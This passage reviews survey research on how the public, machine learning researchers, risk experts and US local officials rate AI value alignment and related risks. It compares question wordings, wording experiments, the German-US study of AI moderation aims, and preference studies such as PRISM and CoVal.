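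The importance scale also limited how far the failure item could score above alignment. Someone who rated alignment "very important" could not rate mass death any higher. This limit doesn't explain why failure scored lower, but that difference may be due to chance. It is more puzzling that a threat to a tenth of humanity didn't score higher than alignment.

For the AI challenges, the researchers asked only about likelihood and importance. A question about severity would have helped to settle the matter. They did ask about severity for the survey's fifteen global risks, and respondents clearly distinguished how likely a disaster was from how bad it would be. Respondents gave weapons of mass destruction a 49% chance of being used within ten years, one of the lowest figures on that list, but rated the potential damage at 3.04 out of 4, the highest.

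A 2023 poll of American voters by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute showed a similar pattern. Dreksler and colleagues report that 70% were very or extremely concerned about AI acting against human values or intentions, and 50% about AI causing human extinction. They caution that such questions rarely make clear whether respondents should consider how likely the danger is or assume it has become real. Respondents may therefore have been less concerned about extinction because they thought it unlikely, or because they did not believe in the danger at all.

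### The words other surveys use

Researchers have surveyed people about alignment so rarely that no standard wording exists. The AI SHARE database, built at Purdue University with several partners, contains 1,872 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Most of its questions about public opinion concern AI in general, and the next largest group concerns particular applications. Alignment is not among the six themes into which Dreksler and colleagues sort the literature, which include awareness of AI, risks and benefits, and regulation.

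The reviewers' discussion of how people weigh AI risks against one another summarises eight pieces of research and gives a rough idea of the vocabulary. Two of them, the 2018 survey and the 2023 poll, mention human values. Three others mention control, in one case because Germans raised it themselves in response to an open question. The reviewers didn't search the literature systematically, so these counts can't show how common each wording is, but they suggest that pollsters find control easier to ask about than values.

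Other studies present the subject differently. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) lists eighteen possible bad outcomes, including "AI becoming uncontrollable" and "loss of personal privacy". Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated how predictable AI's consequences are for society. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, begins its question on the subject with a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

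| Survey | Wording | What could go wrong | Whose wishes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" | A system harms people while doing its job | All humans in the heading, users in the explanation |
| YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI acting against human values or intentions (as summarised by Dreksler and colleagues) | A system conflicts with what people value or intend | Humans in general |
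| British government, 2023 | Loss of control of power-seeking AI systems (as summarised by Dreksler and colleagues) | A system gains power and escapes control | Not stated |
| *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* | "AI becoming uncontrollable" | Nobody can stop or correct AI | Not stated |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" | A system follows instructions too literally | The person giving the instructions |
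| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | "how predictable or unpredictable" the consequences of AI are | Unforeseen consequences, good or bad | Not stated |

These wordings measure different things. Russell's sentence conveys the technical problem best, without mentioning injury or death. The British wording describes systems that seek power, which is close to the deliberate misbehaviour that the 2018 item excluded. "AI becoming uncontrollable" is vaguer and could also attract people who think governments have lost control of technology companies. Someone who expects AI to bring surprising medical discoveries could call its consequences unpredictable without being worried.

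If the wording changed between two surveys, a rise from one to the next therefore does not by itself show growing concern about alignment. A pollster who switched from "human values" to "uncontrollable" could get a different figure even if people's opinions had stayed the same.

### What happens when researchers vary the wording

In a randomised wording experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, so any difference between the groups' answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The 2018 survey included several such experiments, but none varied the description of alignment.

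In one survey, respondents said how far they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than 80% agreed, whichever term they saw. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.49 for AI, 1.46 for AI and robots, and 1.40 for robots, and differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). But so many people already agreed that a more alarming term could not have raised the average much.

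The term used strongly affected which products people thought the technology included. GovAI asked four groups which of ten products use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with one term per group. In the AI group, 36% said Google Search uses the technology, compared with 52% in the automation group and 22% in the robotics group. Answers differed significantly between groups for every product except social robots. People who agree that both AI and robots need careful management may therefore be thinking of quite different machines.

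*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argues that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different responses, and that the time horizon can do the same in questions about automation. The time horizon made no clear difference in the 2018 survey. When the statement that AI and automation will create more jobs than they eliminate had no time limit, 27% of respondents agreed. With limits of 10, 20 and 50 years, 21 to 22% agreed, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Changing the horizon from five years to a lifetime could still matter more in a question about a person's own job, because it affects whether the person will have retired by then.

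A longer text had a clearer effect. In the experiment on a US–China arms race, one group read that both countries might deploy military systems they couldn't fully understand or control, followed by Elon Musk's warning about a third world war. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support for more investment in military AI was 0.43 in this group and 0.65 in the group without extra text, calculated from GovAI's published counts. The difference of 0.22 is 2.7 times its standard error. A third group read the same passage about control with a Stephen Hawking quotation that ended hopefully, and its average of 0.56 was not clearly different from either of the others.

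Reading the warning about uncontrollable weapons apparently made people warier of building them, but it did not measurably increase support for cooperating with China to avoid the dangers. This is the closest the 2018 survey came to an experiment on loss of control, but the text also mentioned nuclear weapons and world war, which could have caused the effect.

More recent experiments suggest that what respondents are told about safeguards can change their answers considerably. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose most advanced model they believed to have subjective experience, then measured support on a scale from −2 to 2. Among people who read nothing about safeguards, the average was 0.04 and 42% were supportive. When the text said there were no safeguards, the average fell to −0.70 and 21% were supportive.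 When it said safeguards were in place, the average was 0.25 and 48% were supportive, an increase too small to rule out chance.

The experiment was about machine consciousness, so its figures can't be applied to alignment. But if people tend to assume that someone has already taken precautions, they may rate alignment as less urgent than they would if they were told otherwise in the explanation. The 2018 item gave respondents no information about precautions.

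Even wordings with the same meaning can produce different answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper about the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots, includes a small survey in which people rated two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording. Ratings shifted by 17.7 points on average, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. About 13% of participants gave ratings at least 15 points apart for prompts with the same meaning, so a few people whose ratings changed a lot probably account for much of the average. With only two pairs, the survey shows that such shifts can happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

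The most useful experiment would show one group the phrase "aligned with human values", a second "under human control" and a third Russell's sentence, and keep the rest of the questionnaire the same. No such experiment seems to exist. The 2018 importance ratings were so close that even a modest wording effect could have moved alignment several places up or down the list.

### Whether people know the term

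Knowledge of alignment is uneven even among specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, while 47% said they knew it well or fairly well. The survey also found that 58% had little or no familiarity with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

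There seems to be no comparable figure for the general public, but it is very likely lower, because many people have trouble with more common terms. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, reviewed by Dreksler and colleagues, 42% could give a plausible definition of AI and a quarter thought it simply meant robots. In 2023, 64% of Britons told Ipsos they had a good understanding of AI. The difference may be partly because people had learned more, but people also tend to overestimate what they know, and few surveys test this. Dreksler and colleagues note that many questionnaires assume respondents are familiar with AI.

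The share of "I don't know" answers in 2018 gives a little indirect evidence of how clear the explanation was. That share was 14.8% for the importance of alignment, compared with 11.2% for autonomous vehicles and 15.4% for critical AI systems failure. The explanation was evidently clear enough for most people to answer, but they may not have understood the problem as researchers do, since anyone can have an opinion on whether machines should physically harm people.

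*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on a repeated American survey, explains that the researchers deliberately leave terms undefined because they consider people's differing interpretations part of the public opinion they want to measure over time. This is reasonable for a phrase like "AI video game characters", which most people can picture. But "alignment" has everyday meanings unrelated to AI, such as the alignment of a car's wheels, and a respondent who knew only those would have to guess what the question was about.

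## How specialists and officials rank alignment compared with the public

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 rated value alignment as less important than the American public had in 2018. Baobao Zhang, who had co-written the 2018 study, and five colleagues asked the researchers about the same thirteen challenges as in that study and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers gave alignment an average of 2.35, compared with the public's 2.55. Alignment ranked tenth on the researchers' list and sixth on the public's.

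### Machine learning researchers in 2019

The team emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. One in ten could win a $250 gift card. The paper's analysis of the thirteen challenges covers 430 people who each rated five, so each average is based on 147 to 179 answers.

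| Challenge | Researchers, 2019 | Public, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice bias | 2.59 | 2.53 | +0.06 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 | +0.02 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.57 | 2.47 | +0.10 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 | −0.07 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 | −0.03 |
| Digital manipulation | 2.47 | 2.53 | −0.06 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 | −0.11 |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 | −0.07 |
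| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 | −0.19 |
| **Value alignment** | **2.35** | **2.55** | **−0.20** |
| Technological unemployment | 2.27 | 2.50 | −0.23 |
| Hiring bias | 2.18 | 2.54 | −0.36 |
| US–China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 | −0.75 |

The gap for alignment is about three times its standard error (0.067), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also name unemployment and hiring bias as challenges that researchers rated significantly lower than the public did. They leave out cyber attacks, although that gap is almost as large as the one for alignment and has a smaller standard error (0.054). Researchers rated critical AI systems failure slightly higher than the public did, but that difference could be due to chance (standard error 0.058).

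Researchers also distinguished more sharply between the challenges than the public did. Researchers put data privacy 0.20 ahead of alignment, a gap of 2.6 standard errors, while the public put it 0.07 ahead. Researchers also put surveillance 0.18 ahead of alignment. Cyber attacks were 0.05 ahead but statistically tied with alignment, as were disease diagnosis, digital manipulation, autonomous weapons and technological unemployment.

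### What each group read

The public and the surveyed researchers saw the same heading for value alignment, which Zhang and colleagues also use as their definition in a footnote. The public also read two sentences of explanation. The questionnaire in the paper's appendix shows that the researchers got only the heading, so they had to decide for themselves what could go wrong.

The missing explanation may have lowered researchers' rating for alignment, but missing explanations didn't lower their ratings consistently. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, which contains the public's questionnaire, explains hiring bias and criminal justice bias in almost the same words. Researchers saw neither explanation, and they rated hiring bias 0.36 lower than the public did and criminal justice bias 0.06 higher.

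For critical AI systems failure, the public rated failures that could kill a tenth of humanity, while researchers rated a regional power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash. The researchers' higher average therefore doesn't show that they took mass death more seriously than the public did. The team also changed "arms race" to "competition" in the item on the United States and China, which may explain part of the largest gap in the table.

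The answer format differed too. The public estimated each challenge's likelihood, then rated its importance by choosing one of four labels. Researchers rated only importance, using a slider that allowed decimals. A researcher who considered alignment very important but not quite a top concern could enter 2.7, whereas a member of the public with the same opinion would probably have ticked "very important", which counted as a 3. This would have lowered researchers' averages for every challenge.

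### Possible reasons for the lower rating

Researchers may have understood "aligned with human values" differently from the public. The same questionnaire included questions about AI safety research, described as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. Of the respondents, 3% had never heard of such research, 15% said they were very familiar with it, and 68% wanted it to have a higher priority than it had at the time.

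People who want more research into following human intentions evidently don't dismiss alignment. They may have found "human values" too vague, or wondered whose values the item meant. They may also have seen alignment as a technical problem rather than something for companies and governments to manage. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the low rating of US–China competition. This explanation seems weak for alignment, because the question on safety research listed the tech industry and governments among those who might give it priority. That question was also about a change from the present, so someone could want more safety research and still consider privacy more important.

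Doubt about the scenario is harder to test, because the team didn't ask researchers how likely each challenge was. Both groups rated importance over the next ten years, but they expected very different amounts of AI progress in that time. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2019) compared the public's forecasts of machines that outperform people at nearly all economically relevant tasks with forecasts AI researchers had made in 2016. When the Centre combined each group's answers in the same way, the public gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2026, and the researchers by 2061. The researchers had a stricter definition, machines better than all humans at all tasks, but the Centre doubts that this explains the 35-year gap. A researcher who expected such machines around 2061 had less reason to call alignment urgent before 2029.

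Another explanation is that technical people rate every AI problem lower. In the public survey, people with computer science or engineering degrees did so, and Zhang called this techno-optimism in *How social science research can inform AI governance*, a talk about the survey. That label doesn't fit well with the regressions in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, which control for other characteristics. Degree holders gave lower importance ratings and programmers did not, but programming experience was more strongly associated with support for AI development. On a scale from −2 to 2, people with programming experience supported it 0.30 points more than others, while a degree made a difference of only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.09.

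The 2019 researchers also rated three items higher on average than the public did. Excluding alignment and the unusual item on China, their ratings averaged 0.09 below the public's, which would account for a little under half of the alignment gap. The remaining 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could explain it.

Even that general difference may have little to do with technical knowledge. Researchers in the sample had finished their first degree in 2009 on average, so most were probably in their early thirties, and younger members of the public also gave lower ratings than older ones. Men made up 91% of the researchers and rated the challenges 0.28 points lower than the other respondents. If half the sample had been men, with each group's ratings unchanged, the researchers' average would have been 0.12 higher. Neither age nor sex explains why the researchers rated alignment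 so much lower than autonomous vehicles. The gap is 0.22 points in the paper's regression and remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The public rated the two almost the same.

Differences between the researchers who answered the survey and those who did not could have raised or lowered the average rating for alignment. Zhang and colleagues compared the people who answered with 446 randomly chosen people who did not. Those who answered were more likely to work in academia (80% compared with 68%) and had published less influential work, with an average h-index of 14 compared with 20. (An h-index of 14 means having 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.) The larger share of academics hardly affects the alignment average, since academics averaged 2.36 and people in industry 2.38. Interest in AI governance is a more serious source of bias, because researchers with that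 interest were probably more willing to answer a survey about it. They presumably rate its problems highly, in which case the typical researcher cared even less about alignment than these averages suggest.

Ratings differed more by where researchers had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia (55 people) gave alignment 2.51, close to the American public's rating, while those with one from North America (36) gave it 2.18 and those with one from Europe (42) gave it 2.23. These groups are small, and comparing thirteen challenges across several regions will produce some gaps of this size by chance. Still, the figures suggest that nationality isn't the reason for the researchers' lower average, because the 31 who had studied in the United States gave alignment 2.19, even further below the American public's rating than the sample as a whole.

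The figures show that researchers did not consider every problem less important, and that a comparison on critical failures is meaningless. The difference on alignment seems more likely to come from a combination of younger respondents, a finer answer scale, a missing explanation and longer timelines than from any single cause, but the paper's figures cannot separate these effects.

### Specialists since 2025

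The researchers answered three years before ChatGPT appeared, and no later survey seems to have put the same thirteen items to specialists and the public. The closest recent exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. This procedure, called a Delphi study, is meant to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding.

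For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If nobody took extra precautions, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyber attacks (3.49 each), followed by the concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44). Misalignment and loss of privacy were not among these five.

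Misalignment looks more serious if one considers only the worst outcomes. The experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe with cost-effective precautions, 8 points lower than without them. That implies about 17% without precautions, well above the 12.8% for false information, although false information had the higher average severity. A problem that is probably moderate but could be disastrous ranks higher on chance of catastrophe than on average severity. The experts also disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

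All the experts could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber attacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities each got about 22%. Again, neither misalignment nor privacy made the top five. But the description of "dangerous capabilities" included harm from misaligned systems, so some experts who worried about alignment may have chosen that instead.

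These results can't show whether specialists have changed their minds since 2019. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risks rather than a cross-section of machine learning researchers, and they acknowledge that volunteers for such a study may be unusually worried. They asked how much harm to expect, not how important each problem is to manage, and they did not survey the public. The study does show that privacy's lead over alignment in 2019 is not a reliable guide to what risk specialists think now, and that alignment isn't their top concern either.

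Specialists also disagree about whether AI could escape human control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes two camps among its 111 experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An average rating of alignment can therefore combine two groups with opposite views, and which group is larger depends on who is surveyed.

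Some recent surveys have asked specialists and the public similar questions about AI in general rather than alignment. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public expected AI's long-term impact to be favourable. The paper compares this with Pew Research Center's 2025 figures of 56% for experts and 17% for the public. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys. Optimism about AI's overall impact doesn't show where someone would rank alignment. For example, a person may expect great benefits because they think others will take the risks seriously.

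Other surveys ask specialists which research to pursue. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers from industry, academia and civil society to assess 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security by importance and by how feasible progress is. The results can help a funder choose between projects, but few citizens could answer such questions.

A group can be less alarmed than the general public without having technical expertise. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. Some of the gap may exist because the voters were more inclined to agree with whatever statement they read.

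### Local officials in the United States

Elected officials usually lack specialist knowledge, but they can turn concerns into rules. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They did not ask about value alignment by name. The closest item was about regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", which combines three goals and doesn't mention human values or intentions.

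Across both years, 72% of officials thought such regulation would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050, while 80% said the same of stricter data privacy rules and 76% of retraining for workers. Privacy's 8-point lead over such regulation exceeds the margin of error for the gap, which is at most about 4 points if all of the roughly 1,000 officials rated both policies. Only 52% supported checking hiring systems for bias, so the officials were more selective than the public had been in its importance ratings.

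Privacy's lead may reflect what officials expected. 83% predicted that AI would lead to more surveillance by 2050, and 64% predicted that it would lead to worse data security. Because officials judged each policy separately, the 8-point gap doesn't mean they would have chosen privacy rules over safety rules.

Officials' support for AI rules differed by party, unlike the public's importance ratings. Democratic officials supported rules for safe, robust and fair AI more than Republican officials did, even though the two parties had similar expectations about most of AI's effects. Between the two surveys, support for regulating AI in general rose from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials and from 43% to 68% among Republican officials. Hatz and colleagues note that ChatGPT was released between the surveys but cannot rule out other causes. Among officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make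 decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

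## Which kinds of alignment Germans and Americans support

The 2018 item combined safety, trustworthiness and human values in one goal, so it could not show whether people want some kinds of alignment more than others. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist in Germany, and Adrian Rauchfleisch, a journalism scholar in Taiwan, asked about four kinds separately in March 2024. Their study, *Public Opinion on the Politics of AI Alignment*, was published in *Social Media + Society* in December 2025 and treats alignment as how well AI systems meet the public's expectations. An April 2025 preprint, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, contains the full question texts and regression tables.

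The study is about AI moderation, or deliberate intervention in what an AI system produces. Developers may intervene to make the output more accurate and reliable, make it safer, reduce bias, or promote an aspirational picture of society. These aims can conflict. For example, a chatbot that correctly explains how to make a nerve agent is accurate but unsafe.

Reducing bias is different from promoting an ideal. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, but an image generator draws women in only 10% of its pictures of doctors. A developer who raises the share to 40% is reducing bias, but one who raises it to 50% in the belief that half of doctors should be women is promoting an ideal and deliberately departing from the facts.

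### Support for the four aims

Without reading any examples like these, respondents rated how important four criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). They were therefore answering as customers, whereas the 2018 survey asked what companies and governments should manage.

| Aim | What respondents rated | US mean | German mean | Gap | Gap with controls |
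|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | The service "consistently provides accurate and reliable information or results" | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Safety | Measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Bias mitigation | Efforts to "identify and reduce biases in AI outputs" and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Aspirational picture of society | The AI aims to "highlight and encourage positive societal values" | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

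The online panel Prolific recruited 1,800 American adults between 1 and 6 March 2024, with quotas for age, sex and party. The researchers excluded 44 people who failed an attention check, leaving 1,756. The company Bilendi recruited 1,800 Germans between 14 and 18 March, with quotas for age, gender and region.

Germans and Americans both rated accuracy and safety highest, but Germans put safety slightly ahead, while Americans clearly preferred accuracy. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe support as lower for aims that depend on contested values than for uncontroversial ones. This fits the German figures fairly well, since Germans rated bias mitigation 0.54 points below safety. Americans rated bias mitigation almost as highly as safety, and their support fell sharply only for the aspirational aim, by a full point. That aim still scored above the middle of the scale in both countries.

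On average, Americans support all four aims more than Germans do. The abstract describes this difference as consistent, but the gap for the aspirational aim is only about twice its standard error (0.058), and it disappears when the researchers control for age, gender, education, AI use, ideology, party and support for free speech. The other three gaps remain.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the gaps to Americans' greater involvement with AI. In the survey, 11% of Americans and 27% of Germans said they never used AI applications, and average use on a seven-point scale was 3.18 in the United States and 2.70 in Germany. But individual use explains very little of the difference in support. Each additional point of use is associated with a 0.09-point higher rating for accuracy, so the 0.48-point difference in use accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.88-point gap between the countries. The researchers'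 idea of involvement also includes exposure to AI through public debate and institutions, which this calculation doesn't capture.

Germans may tend to choose lower numbers on such scales, although they agreed more strongly than Americans with two statements in favour of free speech (5.87 compared with 5.56 on a seven-point scale). The two panels could also differ in ways unrelated to nationality, since people who regularly take studies on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than the average American.

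Comparing the aims within each country avoids some of these problems. The average rating across the four aims was 5.44 in the United States and 4.90 in Germany. Germans rated safety lower than Americans did, but further above their own average (0.39 points, compared with 0.21 for Americans). The aspirational aim was 0.47 points below the German average and 0.89 below the American one.

### Which people support each aim

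The preprint also has a separate regression for each country. Each cell in the table below gives the American figure first, then the German one. For AI use, free speech and ideology, each figure is the difference in rating for each additional point on a seven-point scale. For party and gender, each figure is the difference in rating between two groups. An asterisk means that chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero less than 5% of the time.

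| Characteristic | Accuracy (US / Germany) | Safety (US / Germany) | Bias mitigation (US / Germany) | Aspirational picture (US / Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More AI use | −0.01 / 0.18* | −0.03 / 0.14* | 0.03 / 0.26* | 0.15* / 0.29* |
| More support for free speech | 0.12* / 0.25* | −0.01 / 0.21* | 0.02 / 0.14* | −0.02 / 0.12* |
| Further to the right | −0.05* / −0.12* | −0.04 / −0.10* | −0.11* / −0.16* | 0.02 / −0.13* |
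| Democrat or Green supporter | 0.04 / 0.30* | 0.16 / 0.31* | 0.05 / 0.40* | 0.26* / 0.32* |
| Woman | 0.18* / 0.17* | 0.69* / 0.29* | 0.53* / 0.11 | 0.22* / 0.03 |

AI use is much more strongly associated with support in Germany. A German who scored 5 for AI use would rate bias mitigation about one point higher than a similar German who never used AI (4 × 0.26 = 1.04). Among Americans, the difference is about 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. The aspirational aim is the only one that American AI users valued more than non-users did.

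In Germany, supporters of free speech rated all four aims higher. This surprised the researchers, because supporters of free speech often oppose moderation on social media. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think AI output deserves the same protection as human speech. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers throughout a questionnaire, which would make almost any two ratings rise together, but this would not explain why the pattern is so much weaker in the United States.

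Right-leaning Germans valued the aspirational aim less than left-leaning Germans did, while American liberals and conservatives with otherwise similar characteristics barely differed. In the regression tables, the estimate for ideology is −0.13 for Germans and 0.15 higher, or 0.02, for Americans. The preprint's text reverses this result, describing ideology as a significant predictor in the United States and taking this as a sign that the American debate is more developed and polarised.

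German Green supporters rated every aim 0.30 to 0.40 points higher than other Germans with the same ideology. Democrats differed clearly from other Americans only on the aspirational aim. Party could still matter in the United States despite the small differences, because most Democrats are also liberal and a regression can't easily separate party from ideology.

American women rated safety 0.69 points higher than American men did, the largest figure in the table and almost twice the gap in average safety ratings between the two countries. They also rated bias mitigation 0.53 points higher. The researchers had expected women to support these aims more because women are more exposed to digital harms, but this does not explain why the gender gap on safety was less than half as large in Germany.

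### Whether exposure to AI makes opinion more uniform

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that opinion is more uniform in the United States because Americans have more contact with AI. Their evidence is that AI use and support for free speech predict Americans' ratings less well than Germans'. But American opinion could still vary widely for other reasons, and readers can check whether it does using the preprint's figures.

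The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, so it would be smaller if Americans agreed with one another more. The table also shows how much of this variation the seven characteristics in the regressions, including age and education, together explain.

| Aim | Standard deviation, US | Standard deviation, Germany | Variation explained, US | Variation explained, Germany |
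|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 1.28 | 1.66 | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Safety | 1.68 | 1.75 | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Bias mitigation | 1.61 | 1.71 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Aspirational picture of society | 1.78 | 1.69 | 2.6% | 7.8% |

Americans' answers were clearly more uniform than Germans' only for accuracy. Their average of 6.02 was close to the maximum of 7, which left less room for answers to differ. The spread of Americans' answers was 4% smaller than in Germany for safety, 6% smaller for bias mitigation and 5% larger for the aspirational aim.

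Whether Americans' or Germans' answers were easier to predict from their characteristics depended on the aim. For safety, the seven characteristics explained twice as much variation in the United States as in Germany, mainly because gender and age mattered more. For the aspirational aim, they explained less in the United States than in Germany, and they don't explain why Americans disagreed more about that aim.

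Americans who used AI a lot and those who hardly used it gave similar ratings for accuracy, safety and bias mitigation, whereas Germans' ratings differed with how much they used AI. Americans' greater exposure to AI could be the reason, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and comparing them in a single month can't show which difference is responsible. A better test would be to survey the same Germans over several years and check whether their opinions converge as AI becomes more common.

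The researchers warn that the national differences may shrink as AI use in the two countries converges. In *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, Jungherr (2026) studies opinion on AI in the military and the police, using a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including Germany and the United States.

### What a question about "human values" leaves out

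Of the four aims, only the aspirational one mentioned values, and it came last in both countries. In 2018, by contrast, Americans gave a high rating to the bundled item that included "aligned with human values". The wording may explain the difference, since an AI system that respects people's values sounds reassuring, while one that encourages values may sound preachy.

The German and American ratings cannot establish that people support human values in general but disagree about particular ones, because the phrase "positive societal values" doesn't name any. A socialist and a conservative could both give it a 7 with opposite societies in mind, so a survey would have to ask people which values they mean to show disagreement. In Germany, answers about the aspirational aim were also no more spread out than answers about safety.

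*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* does this with 1,500 answers from an earlier survey called PRISM. English-speaking online workers from 75 countries imagined they were instructing an AI language model and described in a few sentences how it should behave. Researchers sorted the answers by the values they expressed. About 49% asked for truthfulness, which fits the high ratings for accuracy in Germany and the United States. Helpfulness and friendliness came next with 23%, while 21% wanted the system to protect people from harm and 12% wanted equality or social justice.

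People who asked for truthfulness often meant different things by it. Most just wanted facts. Some wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted it to rely on experts, and a few wanted it to state unpopular views. A chatbot could hardly satisfy all of them on a question such as vaccine safety. People who want accuracy also do not always recognise it. In one of the 50 PRISM conversations that the researchers examined, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. In two others, users picked the answer with the most mistakes.

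Respondents disagreed more openly about how human a system should seem and how strictly it should limit its output. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, such as rules against offensive content, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often as censorship. The researchers call both subjects controversial, but only 38 of the 1,500 respondents opposed guardrails. Most didn't mention guardrails at all, perhaps because they had no opinion or took them for granted.

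The answers about bias are the most relevant to whose values AI should follow. About 18% of respondents objected to systems that try to influence users or take sides. Some complained of a white, male, European viewpoint and others of a "woke/liberal" one. Both groups could have agreed that AI should be unbiased, but removing the bias that one group complained about might have looked to the other like adding more bias. The objection to being influenced may also help explain the low rating of the aspirational aim, since some people may not want a machine to promote values even if they share them.

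These percentages depend partly on the judgement of the people who sorted the answers. When two of them independently sorted a tenth of the sample, their agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also describe the answers as top-of-mind, so many people may care about a value that few mentioned.

### How people judge particular answers

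Researchers also show people several chatbot answers and ask which they prefer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries, roughly a third of the participants being in the United States, ranked four answers to each request. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

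The 80% figure deserves some caution, partly because OpenAI has an interest in showing that people like its rules. The company also acknowledges that the model it used to apply the rules had already been trained on data about human preferences, so the model's judgments may have matched participants' partly because of that training rather than the rules themselves. On the other hand, the requests covered subjects on which OpenAI expected opinions to differ, and agreement might have been higher for everyday requests about recipes or train times.

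A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), gives participants' reasons and includes about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. Participants were given some of the criteria and wrote others themselves. They rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

In one request, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants' average ratings were negative for helping the manager, even within the law, but positive for both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. In another, a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. One positively rated criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. Some criteria were rated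 only by the person who wrote them, so a positive rating doesn't always mean broad support. The criteria still conflict, since no single answer could meet them all.

The follow-up also shows how averages can hide disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new answers and asked 982 people to rank them. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. Part of this difference arises because averaging removes careless rankings as well as real disagreement. Even so, a system that follows the average preference will often give a person the answer they like less.

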